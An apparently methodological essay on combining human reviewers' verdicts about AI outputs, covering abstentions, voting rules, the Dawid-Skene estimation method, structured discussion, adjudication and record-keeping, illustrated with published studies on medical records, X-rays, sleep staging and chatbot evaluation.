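| Three that match | 98.5% |

A two-to-one vote is no more reliable than one verdict, because two opposing verdicts cancel out and leave one. By this calculation, accept-accept-abstain is better evidence than accept-accept-reject. But reviewers probably abstain most on hard outputs, where their colleagues are also less accurate. If accuracy falls to 65% on those outputs, two matching verdicts are right 78% of the time. A team can check how accurate reviewers are on outputs with one abstention by asking an adjudicator to judge a sample of them.

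### The myeloma study

*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such rules in practice. The study tested AI systems that answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from medical records that often cover many years. Doctors answered the same questions before the systems were evaluated, and the final answers served as the answer key. Although the doctors didn't judge the systems' outputs, combining their answers poses the same problem as combining verdicts.

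The study used 500 questions about 100 patients. Two hundred needed a single record, such as whether the patient was taking a certain drug. Another 200 required connecting records from different dates, and 100 required checking a patient against a set of criteria, such as eligibility for a treatment. Two of four oncologists independently answered each question. They were instructed to tick an abstain box when the records up to a given date didn't clearly support an answer.

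| What the two oncologists did | What happened next | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer | That answer became final | 326 |
| Gave different answers, or one abstained | A senior haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) gave the final answer | 143 |
| Gave different answers, or one abstained | The haematologist abstained too, and the question was dropped | 2 |
| Both abstained | The researchers dropped the question without adjudication | 29 |

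When one oncologist abstained, the haematologist checked the other oncologist's answer independently rather than accepting it by default. This is a good rule because an abstention is a warning that the records may not support any answer. It also added little work here, since the paper's breakdown implies that only about eight of the 143 adjudicated questions had a single abstention.

Most of the differences the haematologist adjudicated hardly mattered. In 39% of the adjudicated cases the two answers were interchangeable, for instance differing only in wording or format, and in 36% one doctor had made a slip with no bearing on treatment. Only 8% were clinically significant disagreements. A team with a similar task could send fewer cases to adjudication by deciding in advance which answers count as the same.

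Dropping the double abstentions is harder to defend. All 31 dropped questions came from the two harder groups, 21 from the 200 about different dates and 10 from the 100 about criteria. The best system matched the final answer on 86.5% of the single-record questions, 79.7% of the questions about different dates and 66.9% of those about criteria. Its overall score on the remaining 469 questions was 80.1%.

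Excluding questions can raise a system's score in two ways. First, it changes the mix of questions, though this made almost no difference here. Weighting the three groups as originally drawn gives 79.9%. Second, it can remove the hardest questions within each group, and we can't tell from the published scores how the system would have done on those. If it had failed all 31 excluded questions, it would have scored 75.2% on the full 500, and if it had answered half of them correctly, 78.3%.

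Some of the dropped questions may have had no answer in the records. The correct response would then have been to say so, and the study didn't test whether the systems would do that or invent an answer. A team that drops such outputs should report how many there were and in which groups, as Moll and colleagues did. It could also keep them as a separate test in which the right answer is "this isn't in the records".

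Some of the final answers were also wrong. The haematologist later examined 115 questions that the best system had answered differently from the key in one run, and attributed 11 of the differences to errors in the key. Nobody rechecked the answers that the system had matched, so any mistakes it shared with the doctors remain in the key.

### Escalation in SafeTutors

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used several rules for combining verdicts. Its test of AI tutors consists of computer-generated student messages, each meant to elicit a particular kind of bad teaching, such as handing over the answer. Human reviewers checked a sample of these messages in stages.

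In the crowd stage, three online workers judged whether a message fitted the risk it was supposed to test. Each could answer "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure", and the majority answer was used. In one published example, a message with two "aligned" answers and one "unsure" counted as aligned. If the workers gave one of each answer, the message went to a senior researcher.

Hazra and colleagues report that 152 of 3,600 messages (4.2%) had to be escalated to an adjudicator. The denominator is doubtful, because they also state that 24 workers labelled 150 messages each. That makes 3,600 labels and, at three labels per message, only 1,200 messages. The escalation rate would then be 12.7%, and anyone who uses the lower figure to budget for adjudicators might need three times as many as planned.

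Their rule also leaves some messages without a usable label. If two workers are unsure and one answers "aligned", the majority is "unsure", but the adjudication protocol covers only messages on which all three workers differ. Escalating every message with fewer than two substantive answers would have been safer.

The senior researcher handled conflicts between stages separately. Undergraduates first checked whether each message was scientifically sound and realistic, and doctoral students then checked whether it matched its intended risk. Of 1,500 messages, 57 passed the first check but failed the second. The senior researcher removed 21 that didn't target the intended risk, and kept and flagged the other 36, which could belong to more than one category.

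It was right not to put these conflicts to a vote, because the two groups hadn't contradicted each other. A message can be realistic and still test the wrong risk. If their labels had been pooled, the "realistic" labels could have outnumbered the "wrong risk" ones. The flag also lets later users leave out the 36 ambiguous messages and check whether their results change.

For a later check on the tutors' replies, two doctoral students labelled each reply safe, unsafe or unsure. They settled disagreements by discussion and sent replies they had both marked unsure to a third reviewer. This keeps difficult cases in the sample, the opposite of what the myeloma researchers did with double abstentions. Adding a third reviewer works only if that person knows something the other two don't.

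### Estimating error rates and labels together

Voting gives every reviewer the same weight, although some are more accurate than others and some reject far too readily. With enough expert-labelled outputs, a team could measure each reviewer's error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate those rates when nobody knows the right answers. It applies the method to patient histories, each recorded by several doctors.

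The method goes back and forth between labels and error rates:

1. Start with a provisional label for every output, such as the majority verdict.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and count how often each reviewer rejects acceptable outputs and accepts unacceptable ones. Count the share of acceptable outputs as well.
3. Use these rates to work out, for each output, the probability that it is acceptable.
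4. Recount the error rates, giving each output the weight of its probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter give a small example of step 3 that can be restated in terms of verdicts. Suppose the current estimate is that 80% of outputs are acceptable. Anna and Ben reject an output, and Carla accepts it. For each possibility, that the output is acceptable or that it is unacceptable, the method multiplies the estimated share of such outputs by the chance that each reviewer would give the verdict they gave if that possibility were true.

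| If the output is | Share of outputs | Anna rejects | Ben rejects | Carla accepts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00975 |
| Acceptable | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0768 |

The probability that the output is unacceptable is

0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768) = 0.11

The output is probably fine even though the majority rejects it, because Anna and Ben often reject good outputs, Carla seldom accepts a bad one, and most outputs are acceptable.

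In step 4, this output counts as 0.89 of an acceptable output that Anna wrongly rejected and 0.11 of an unacceptable one that she rightly rejected. If she rejected 32 of the 80 acceptable outputs among the others, her estimated rate of false rejections rises from 40% (32/80) to 40.7% (32.89/80.89). Ben's and Carla's rates are updated in the same way, and the new rates then change the probabilities for every other output.

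This calculation gives no weight to reviewers who pay no attention. If a reviewer rejects 90% of outputs regardless of quality, their verdict multiplies both rows by the same number, so the result doesn't change. The calculation can also use abstentions. If a reviewer abstains on 30% of unacceptable outputs but only 10% of acceptable ones, their abstention triples the odds that the output is unacceptable.

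Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on labels from up to 25 online workers per item, who chose which meaning a word had in a sentence. Most items received a label with high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The labels cost less than half as much as those from trained annotators. The certainty estimates depend on the method's assumptions.

### When the estimates go wrong

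The main assumption is that reviewers' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. The panel that was misled together on 10% of outputs violates this assumption. If half the outputs are acceptable, the method estimates that each reviewer on that panel is 90% accurate, when the true figure is 80%. It also estimates that unanimous labels have a 99.9% chance of being right, when the true figure is 86%.

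The verdicts would not show that the estimates are wrong, because the wrong estimates reproduce the frequency of every combination of verdicts exactly. Three reviewers can produce eight combinations, so seven proportions are free to vary. The method also has seven unknowns: two error rates for each reviewer and the share of acceptable outputs. Pepe and Janes point out that three sets of results can never show whether errors are independent, as the method assumes. Four or more sets allow some checks, but Pepe and Janes cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that it is usually impossible to tell one pattern of shared errors from another.

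The method can underrate a reviewer whose mistakes are independent. Suppose only two of the three reviewers share a blind spot, the third makes independent mistakes, and all three are still 80% accurate. The method then rates the first two at 90% and the third at 72%, because it treats the pair's extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. It therefore gives less weight to the one person who might have caught their shared mistakes.

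The same thing happens in real data from the hearing tests. The method estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, when 42% did. One test detected 66% of impaired people and gave false alarms for 40% of the others, but by Pepe and Janes's formulas, the method's estimates of these rates were about 84% and 13%. The journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

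The method also has trouble when some outputs are harder to judge than others. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes a reviewer's behaviour is constant and depends on an output only through its true label. Under this assumption, a pharmacist is as likely to miss a glaring overdose as a rare drug interaction. In practice everyone is more likely to miss the rare interaction, which is another source of shared mistakes.

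Estimates of a reviewer's error rates are unstable when data are sparse. If a reviewer has judged 50 outputs and only five were unacceptable, the estimate of how often they accept bad outputs rests on five cases. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the number of unknowns to estimate rises with the number of reviewers times the square of the number of categories, so the number of labels needed rises at least as fast. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes simpler models for sparse data, including one that estimates a single set of error rates for the whole panel.

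The method can also get the labels backwards. If most reviewers are wrong more often than right, perhaps because they misread which button means "accept", swapping the two labels explains the verdicts equally well. The method assumes that every output has one true label, so if both verdicts are defensible, it will treat some reasonable reviewers as inaccurate.

Outputs with independently checked labels are the best protection against most of these failures. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI classifiers, which sorted comments in code by how programmers had used AI. Two sets of labels are too few for the method to work on its own, because with two reviewers and two possible verdicts there are five unknowns and only three free proportions. The researchers therefore took their starting estimates from 400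 comments that people had labelled, and set the method to favour the assumption that the classifiers are usually right.

That gives the calculation a sensible starting point, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the two classifiers share. A stricter test is to keep some of the checked labels out of the calculation and compare them with its results. If the method assigns 99% certainty to its results for a group of outputs, but only 86% of them match the checked labels, the reviewers' mistakes are probably not independent, and the team should not rely on the estimated certainty.

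## Settling disputed outputs by discussion

Voting and statistical estimates produce a label without anyone finding out why the reviewers disagreed. In the ibuprofen case, the reviewer who accepted the answer may have overlooked the missing warning. Discussion lets a colleague point it out, but it also lets a confident reviewer talk the others out of a correct verdict. The following procedure is meant to limit that risk while keeping the benefit.

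1. Freeze each reviewer's verdict and reason before anyone sees a colleague's.
2. Check that everyone judged the same material, such as the whole conversation and not just the last answer.
3. Write down the exact point in dispute in one sentence.
4. Have each reviewer give evidence and reasons in writing, under a pseudonym, and cite the criterion they are applying.
5. Have everyone vote again in private. They may still abstain.
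6. Stop when the verdicts match, or after two rounds. If reviewers still disagree, record the output as unresolved and pass it to the adjudicator.

Researchers have used most of these steps, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

The third step matters because people asked "Is the ibuprofen answer acceptable?" will mostly repeat their verdicts. A more useful question is "Must the answer mention kidney damage when we don't know which tablets the user takes?" A safety leaflet can settle the medical part of that question, but not what the criterion requires. If the reviewers agree about the medical risk and still disagree about the verdict, they can stop looking for evidence and ask the owner of the criteria.

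### What discussion adds to a vote

When a panel discusses cases until its members agree, a better test than their agreement is whether a second panel, working separately, reaches the same labels. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, ran this test on 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India. They divided nine radiologists into two groups. For each image, three randomly chosen radiologists from each group independently marked whether it showed any of six findings.

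When the three reviewers disagreed, they discussed the image on a website. In each round, they took turns in random order, relabelling the image and leaving anonymous comments for the other two. They stopped when they agreed on everything, including details such as location, or after two rounds. One group could continue for up to three more rounds. Any remaining disagreements were settled by majority vote.

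The table shows chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) between the two groups.

| Finding | One radiologist per group | Majority of three | After two rounds of discussion | "Present" if any of the three saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
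| Nodule (small round spot) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, but discussion made their labels only slightly more reproducible than majority votes. Averaged over the six findings, alpha was 0.37 for single radiologists, 0.52 for majority votes and 0.55 after discussion. About four fifths of the improvement over single radiologists therefore came from taking a majority vote of three readers.

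Discussion made a clear difference only for fractures and fluid. Fractures are easy to miss but easy to recognise once someone points them out, so the other readers usually accepted them quickly. Counting a fracture as present if any reader saw it would have given the same benefit without discussion. That rule did not help with fluid, because the readers had to agree on how much was enough to report. Similarly, a missing warning in a chatbot's answer is easy to recognise once someone points it out, but reviewers have to agree on whether a warning is strong enough, so discussion time is better spent on that question.

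For nodules, agreement between the panels fell slightly. One group often answered "hedge" where it might have said "absent", and the analysis counted a hedge as "present".

The extra rounds of discussion achieved little. For every finding, the largest change came in the first round, and in later rounds reviewers discussing nodules often moved towards "hedge". Two rounds seem enough for a brief visual judgement, though reviewers may need more to judge a long record of an agent's actions.

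Some discussions brought out evidence that a vote would have missed. In one case, most of a panel thought a heart was normal until the dissenter measured its width against the chest and convinced the others. But Duggan and colleagues had no scans of another kind to check the labels against, so they could measure only how consistent the labels were. Both panels settled one case of a possible collapsed lung by discussion, but they reached opposite answers.

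### Which disputes last

In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), 36 sleep experts worked in panels of three. Each panel read one patient's overnight recording and classified each 30-second segment as waking, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or one of three other sleep stages.

The three experts first worked independently and disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments (44%). Each then reviewed the disputes once, in turn. They saw their colleagues' labels and reasons, and had to support their own label with at least one of 36 rules drawn from the standard guideline. After all three turns, 1,667 of the disputes (37%) remained, and full agreement had risen from 56% to 84% of segments.

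Schaekermann and colleagues call this three rounds, but it would have been one round in the X-ray study, where every reader took a turn in each round. A team should therefore define "round" in its stopping rule. Because each expert had only one turn, the first could not reply to the third, and that reply may have been enough to settle some of the remaining disputes.

The next table gives the main variables associated with disagreement, each with a factor calculated from the published coefficients. A factor of 2 means that the odds of disagreement doubled.

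| Factor | Odds of an initial dispute | Odds that a dispute lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Some panel members had at least five years' experience and others less | × 2.0 | × 1.8 |
| Panel members came from different places | × 1.4 | × 1.6 |
| Only some held the main professional credential | no clear effect | × 0.4 |
| They used different filters on the signals | × 1.7 | × 2.3 |
| The patient had Parkinson's disease, compared with a healthy patient | × 2.1 | × 2.5 |
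| The signal was complex overall | × 1.2 | × 0.6 |
| The signal changed a lot within the 30 seconds | no clear effect | × 1.7 |

Complex signals caused more disputes, but those disputes were easier to settle. A team therefore can't use the number of disputes about a kind of output to predict how long they will take to resolve. The second step of the procedure makes sense because people with different filter settings were looking at different pictures. In an early trial session, adjusting the display sometimes ended a dispute without any argument.

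The findings about the experts' backgrounds are less certain than they look, because there were only twelve panels and each read a different patient's recording. A panel that mixed experience levels may also have had a difficult recording, and having thousands of segments from the same twelve recordings doesn't separate the effect of the panel from that of the recording.

The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement about whether a segment showed slow waves, which the guideline uses to identify deep sleep. This disagreement multiplied the odds of a lasting dispute by about 167. Much of that increase follows from the method, because experts who still chose different stages had to cite rules for different stages, and those rules mention different features. The guideline's owners can still use the result to decide which definition to examine first.

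Discussion also significantly reduced the overall share of sleep classified as REM, with changes ranging from −7.5% to +1.4%. Doctors look at REM sleep when they assess Parkinson's disease or check whether treatment for sleep apnoea is working, so a change in the labels could affect a patient's care. The experts said they trusted the final labels more than their first ones, but nobody had an independent answer key to check whether the final labels were more accurate.

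There is some evidence that discussion can make answers more accurate. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Drapeau and others in which online workers who exchanged written arguments did better than statistical methods for combining their answers. In a later experiment, live conversation improved accuracy further.

### Missing context and conflicting standards

Discussion can't supply facts that nobody on the panel has. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) therefore distinguish ambiguous items, which individual reviewers are unsure how to judge, from disputed items, on which reviewers' judgements conflict. They propose adding context for ambiguous items and discussing disputed ones.

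To tell ambiguity from disagreement, the researchers asked online workers to mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. They measured ambiguity as the average width of the ranges. They measured disagreement as the overlap expected if ranges of that width were placed at random, minus the actual overlap.

| | First person | Second person | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
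| Comment A | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| Comment B | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |

Both people are fairly sure about comment A but contradict each other, so they have something to discuss. They agree that comment B could be almost anything, and talking is unlikely to help until someone shows them the comment it was replying to.

Chen and Zhang tested this on 50 word pairs, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, which they rated for toxicity. The context was an example sentence for each word and the parent post for each comment. For the other remedy, small groups discussed the items and wrote new guidelines, for example that criticism of a policy isn't toxic. New workers then rated the items with either the context or the guidelines.

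Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the most ambiguous word pairs and by 25.7% for the most ambiguous comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the most disputed word pairs and by 11.2% for the most disputed comments. Context did not significantly reduce disagreement, nor did the guidelines significantly reduce ambiguity. The guidelines even increased ambiguity on the disputed word pairs, perhaps because they gave people more to consider.

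Each of these groups contained only five items, and items with extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time anyway. The wrong remedy didn't work, which is some evidence that this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect. Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect on either problem. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each item the remedy it seemed to need, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

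The evidence for the method is therefore modest, but the distinction is worth using. A team can ask reviewers whether they are unsure of their own verdict or sure of it but disagree with a colleague. It can then look for the missing information first and discuss only the disputes that remain. Discussion may also be useful for writing rules for later reviewers, which the groups in the study produced instead of verdicts on the items.

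### What two people's agreement leaves untested

Small teams often use two reviewers who meet to settle their differences. Im and a colleague disagreed about at least one question in 62 of the 120 tau2-bench episodes. They had 80 disputed answers in total, of which 19 concerned the task, 30 the change to data and 31 the policy. They met to go through the evidence, wrote down a reason for each decision and settled all 80, although their rules allowed them to leave an answer unresolved.

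Two reviewers did much the same in *Safety-constrained and runtime-assured LLM multi-agent decision making for intelligent vehicle systems* (Dang and Gao, 2026), which tests software that decides how an in-car assistant should respond to things like a tired driver or a warning light. One reviewer was an expert in vehicles and the other in AI and software. They disagreed about some part of the correct response in 64 of 150 scenarios, most often about which actions the assistant had to take. They settled all 64 together under rules fixed in advance. Neither had seen how any of the systems performed, so they couldn't favour one.

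Complete agreement at the end of such a meeting is weak evidence that the labels are right. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them has to give way, and readers can't tell from the final label whether that person was persuaded by better evidence or gave in to someone more patient. Im had designed the study and worked for the same company as the other annotator. This doesn't mean that Im's view prevailed unfairly, and anyone can count how often it prevailed because Im published the original labels. Dang and Gao kept only later reconstructions of the reviewers' original files, so a similar count would be less trustworthy.

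Another pair might also have reached different decisions. The radiologists resolved most of their disputes, but the two panels still agreed poorly about nodules. A team can check by giving a second pair 20 settled disputes with the evidence but not the outcomes. If both pairs chose between accept and reject by tossing a coin, they would match on about 10. If the real pairs match on only 11 or 12, the first pair's decisions mostly reflect which reviewer gave way.

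A meeting also doesn't test what both people already agreed on, which in Im's study was 58 of the 120 episodes. In the vehicle study, both reviewers applied the same safety rules, which Dang and Gao don't claim any expert had separately validated.

### Conformity, seniority and fatigue

Reviewers may join the majority without being persuaded. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, an AI assistant's wrong verdicts misled some workers, though people may respond differently to other reviewers than to software.

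The X-ray study provides some evidence that discussion doesn't simply pull readers towards the majority. Disputes about fractures almost always ended in "present", even when two of the three readers had first said "absent". A lone dissenter can point to a crack in a rib. Nodules are less definite, and when most of a panel had first said "absent", the discussion mostly ended in "absent" too. The majority may have persuaded the dissenters or pressured them, and the study can't distinguish the two.

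To reduce the pressure to agree, a panel can hold the second vote in private and hide the count until everyone has given their reasons. Reviewers who change their verdict should say which piece of evidence changed it. The website in the sleep study displayed the number of votes for each label, which was convenient but also let hesitant reviewers see which answer would end the dispute.

Discussion can also favour senior reviewers. Before their main study, Schaekermann and colleagues recorded 106 minutes of face-to-face discussion among three sleep technologists. The group tended to favour its most dominant members and those who seemed most expert. Something similar happened when the same three people met by video, so the researchers switched to written comments and hid everyone's name and background. In the next trial, with three panels, people made few personal remarks.

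These are observations of a few people, not an experiment that ran the same disputes with and without names, so they don't show how many labels seniority changes. In the main study, panels with mixed credentials were better at settling disputes. Nobody could see the credentials, so simple deference to a title can't explain that result.

Pseudonyms and a random speaking order are still easy precautions. In a small team whose members recognise each other's writing, the most junior reviewer can give their reasons first.

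Fatigue matters because a tired reviewer can end an argument most quickly by giving in. Similarly, "no opinion" was an easy answer late in the surveys that Krosnick and colleagues analysed.

The sleep study shows how large the workload can be. On an average panel, the first expert to review the disputes had about 380 to get through. The researchers based the experts' pay on three hours of work, covering both the initial classification and the review. Even if the classification had taken no time, that would have left less than 30 seconds per dispute.

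A team can discuss disputes in small, shuffled batches and, as with abstentions, check whether reviewers give way more often towards the end of each batch. If they do, the team should shorten the batches and have rested reviewers reconsider some of the late decisions.

### Disputes about principles

Some reviewers will still disagree after seeing the same evidence and having time to think. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists independently rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. They used the same scoring guide and rated eight aspects of each response.

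The psychiatrists' agreement was very poor. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ because of the responses and not the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the greatest harm, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

The differences were also consistent, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Reviewers who agree about psychiatry could still produce such gaps if some mark more strictly than others, so Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three reviewers. Each explained their ratings by a coherent approach to care. One gave priority to safety, another to keeping the person engaged, and the third to the person's cultural background.

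Suppose a user mentions suicide, and the chatbot gives the number of a crisis line and ends the conversation. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might rate this response 5 out of 5, while one who wants to keep the person talking might rate it 1. The average is 3, a mediocre score, though neither psychiatrist thinks the response is mediocre, and a developer who trains a model on that average teaches it neither approach.

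The study involved only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common these approaches are. They also rated isolated messages, so some of their disagreement may have come from different guesses about the user, which more context could reduce. Because they rated independently, their scores don't show how many differences a discussion would have settled.

Even if the reviewers had still disagreed after a discussion, they could have identified the disputed point, such as whether a chatbot should keep talking to someone at risk or hand them over at once. The owner of the criteria can then decide that point for the product, preferably with clinical advice, and reviewers can apply the decision even if they would have chosen differently.

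### Deciding now or leaving the label open

The argument for forcing a decision is that someone may be waiting for it. A chatbot must either send an answer or withhold it, so if the panel records "unresolved", the answer stays available or stays blocked without anyone taking responsibility for the choice. Blocking it may also be unsafe. Jafari and colleagues point out that a chatbot that refuses to engage with someone in crisis may fail to connect them with the help they need.

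The argument for leaving the label open is that a forced label misrepresents what the panel found. If one reviewer gave way only because the form required an answer, a model trained on that label learns a verdict the panel never established, and an automated judge that gives the opposite verdict is marked wrong. One participant in the sleep study wanted panels to recognise "truly subjective cases" instead of creating artificial consensus.

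These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what to do with an output and the other is about what to record. A hospital can block the ibuprofen answer today, because a missing warning could hurt someone, and still record the panel's result as unresolved, along with the reviewers' verdicts.

Scores can also allow for unresolved outputs. Suppose a panel accepts 150 of a chatbot's 200 answers, rejects 40 and leaves 10 unresolved. The acceptance rate is then between 75% and 80%, depending on how many of those 10 would have been accepted. If a rival's range is 65% to 70%, the first chatbot is ahead either way, and nobody needs to spend more time on the 10. If the rival's range is 77% to 82%, the unresolved answers could decide the ranking, and the team should either adjudicate them further or report that it can't tell which chatbot is better.

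Reviewers could use "unresolved" to avoid difficult discussions, just as they can misuse abstention. To prevent this, the team can require them to write down what they still disagree on and what would settle it. If they can name a missing fact, someone should look for it before the case is closed.

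## Recording disagreement and auditing the labels

A bare "reject" looks the same whether three reviewers agreed at once or an adjudicator overruled two of them. Later readers can tell the difference only if the team kept a record, which needs these fields:

- the output, and the version of the criteria that applied
- what each reviewer saw
- each original verdict, with its reason
- any later verdict, and what changed the reviewer's mind
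- the rule for reaching a final label
- the adjudicator, with their verdict and reason
- the final label, and any verdict that still differs from it

Here is a record for the ibuprofen answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Answer 412, with the whole conversation |
| Criteria | Version 1.2: "Must warn of serious risks" |
| Material on screen | The conversation and the ibuprofen safety leaflet; no AI findings and no colleagues' verdicts |
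| Reviewer A, 3 March | Accept: the general advice is sound |
| Reviewer B, 3 March | Reject: no warning about kidney damage |
| Reviewer C, 4 March | Abstain, insufficient evidence: the user didn't name the tablets |
| Second verdicts, 6 March | A and B unchanged; C now rejects, because the leaflet lists several common blood pressure tablets |
| Rule | Unanimous verdicts stand; all other outputs go to the adjudicator |
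| Adjudicator, 7 March | D, a pharmacist with no earlier verdict on this answer: reject, for B's reason |
| Final label | Reject |
| Dissent | A: an occasional dose carries little risk, and a longer warning could put people off useful advice |
| Follow-up | D asked the owner of the criteria which risks count as serious; version 1.3 lists them |

Verdicts can be impossible to interpret without the field for what reviewers saw. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, studied whether AI agents that write research reports tailor their recommendations to the user. In a small audit, people read an agent's work and decided which of two user requirements, P or Q, it suited better. On some pages the researchers had swapped the two letters.

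On one of those pages, about a career plan, both reviewers answered Q, the adjudicator answered P, and the final label is P. Because of the swap, that label follows the two reviewers, and the adjudicator dissented. Anyone who had only the letters would wrongly conclude that the adjudicator had overruled the reviewers.

### Final labels kept apart from individual ones

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) kept its labels in a way that other teams could copy. The test stops an AI agent mid-task, at a point where it could do harm, and prompts the model under test for the next thought and action. For instance, an agent switching off the devices in a house should leave the refrigerator and the security camera on. AI judges label the results.

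To check the judges, the researchers had three people independently label each of 251 samples without seeing the judges' labels. Each sample came with one of three questions: how clearly the agent's reasoning recognised the risk (on four levels), which of six types of action the agent took, or whether the action was safe.

| Question | Items kept | All three agreed | Two agreed | All three differed | Items dropped |
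|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 82 | 41 | 34 | 7 | 1 |
| Type of action | 77 | 54 | 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety | 84 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 243 | 165 | 67 | 11 | 8 |

The safety question had only two possible answers, so at least two of the three people answering it had to agree, and a three-way split was impossible. The zero in that row is therefore not evidence of unusually clear criteria, although agreement on safety was also the highest by other measures.

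Reviewers then assigned final labels to the cases that remained unresolved. Shang and colleagues stored these labels separately from the individual ones. Overwriting the individual labels would have erased the record of disagreement on 78 of the 243 items.

The researchers also explain why they dropped eight items. Four had scenarios with no clear request from the user, so the researchers fixed the test itself by removing those scenarios and others with the same fault. The other four had more than one defensible label. Dropping them is harder to justify, because such cases also occur in the material the judges have to label. The researchers could have kept them and counted any defensible label as correct.

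Dropping items also raises agreement a little. On the 77 items kept for type of action, two annotators picked at random gave the same label 78% of the time. The figure for all 84 items would be 72% if all three annotators had differed on each of the seven dropped items, and 75% if two of the three had agreed on each. Readers can calculate this only because the paper gives the number of dropped items for each question.

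### Records that a team can no longer find

Liu and colleagues were in a worse position because they could find no records of part of their human review. They reported what they recovered.

| Human review | What the paper describes | What the archive holds |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of the test materials | Four students, each judging over 200 items | Two reviewers' answers on 94 items |
| Audit of the agents' behaviour | Two rounds of 312 items | Two reviewers' answers on 13 items, and an adjudicator's on six of them |
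| Agreement rates in earlier drafts | About 100%, 86% and 13.3% for different labels | No data or definitions, so the authors no longer use the rates |

The audit's count of 312 items is the 13 surviving items multiplied by 24. The two reviewers gave the same label on 8 of the 13, which the paper scales up to 192 of 312. Both fractions equal 61.5%, but with only 13 items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between 36% and 82%. If the reviewers had actually matched on 192 of 312 items, the range would narrow to between 56% and 67%. The paper acknowledges that the scaled counts add no evidence, but it prints them in a table in the main text, where a hurried reader could take them for 312 separate judgements.

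The reviewers' surviving answers are useful partly because they reveal a weakness in the screening. Each of the 94 items described two versions of a user, and an item passed only if both reviewers approved it on all five criteria. Thirty-nine items passed. One reviewer approved exactly those 39, and the other approved 92, including those 39, so the second reviewer had no effect on the outcome. A team that kept only the final list could truthfully call it "approved by two independent reviewers", and readers would trust it too much.

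The archive also shows that the researchers changed their rule for handling disagreements. They had planned to send every disagreement to a third reviewer, but once both sets of answers were in, they decided to exclude disputed items instead. The change is less worrying because they made it before they unblinded the answers and before they ran any agents on the items. Readers can judge this only because the archive preserves the date of the change.

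Gaps like these are apparently common. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025. It describes a "documentation debt", in which nobody writes down the judgement calls annotators make, such as what to do with a near miss. It also criticises teams for treating labels as permanent when the norms behind them change. Dating each verdict would at least show how old a label is.

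### How unresolved outputs change a score

Suppose a panel accepts 70 of a chatbot's answers, rejects 20 and leaves 10 unresolved. The pass rate depends on how the team treats the 10 unresolved answers.

| Treatment of the 10 unresolved answers | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Leave them out | 70 / 90 | 77.8% |
| Count them as passes | 80 / 100 | 80% |

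A rival chatbot with 74 answers accepted, 26 rejected and none unresolved would score 74% under all three treatments. The first chatbot would score higher than this rival under two of them and lower under the third. The team should therefore choose the treatment in advance, as it does the voting rule.

Leaving out the unresolved answers gives the same result as assuming they would pass as often as the rest, but disputed answers are probably worse than average. If half of them deserved to pass, the true rate would be 75%. The team should report the range, 70% to 80%, with the three counts.

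The AI judges in *AURA-Eval* are a real case of this. Shang and colleagues compared a panel of five judges with a panel of three. They took the most common label from each panel and left out items on which the panel had tied. (The counts of matches follow from the published percentages.)

| | Five judges | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a most common label | 226 | 233 |
| Ties | 17 | 10 |
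| Labels that matched the human reference | 173 | 174 |
| Accuracy without the ties | 76.5% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy with ties counted as failures | 71.2% | 71.6% |

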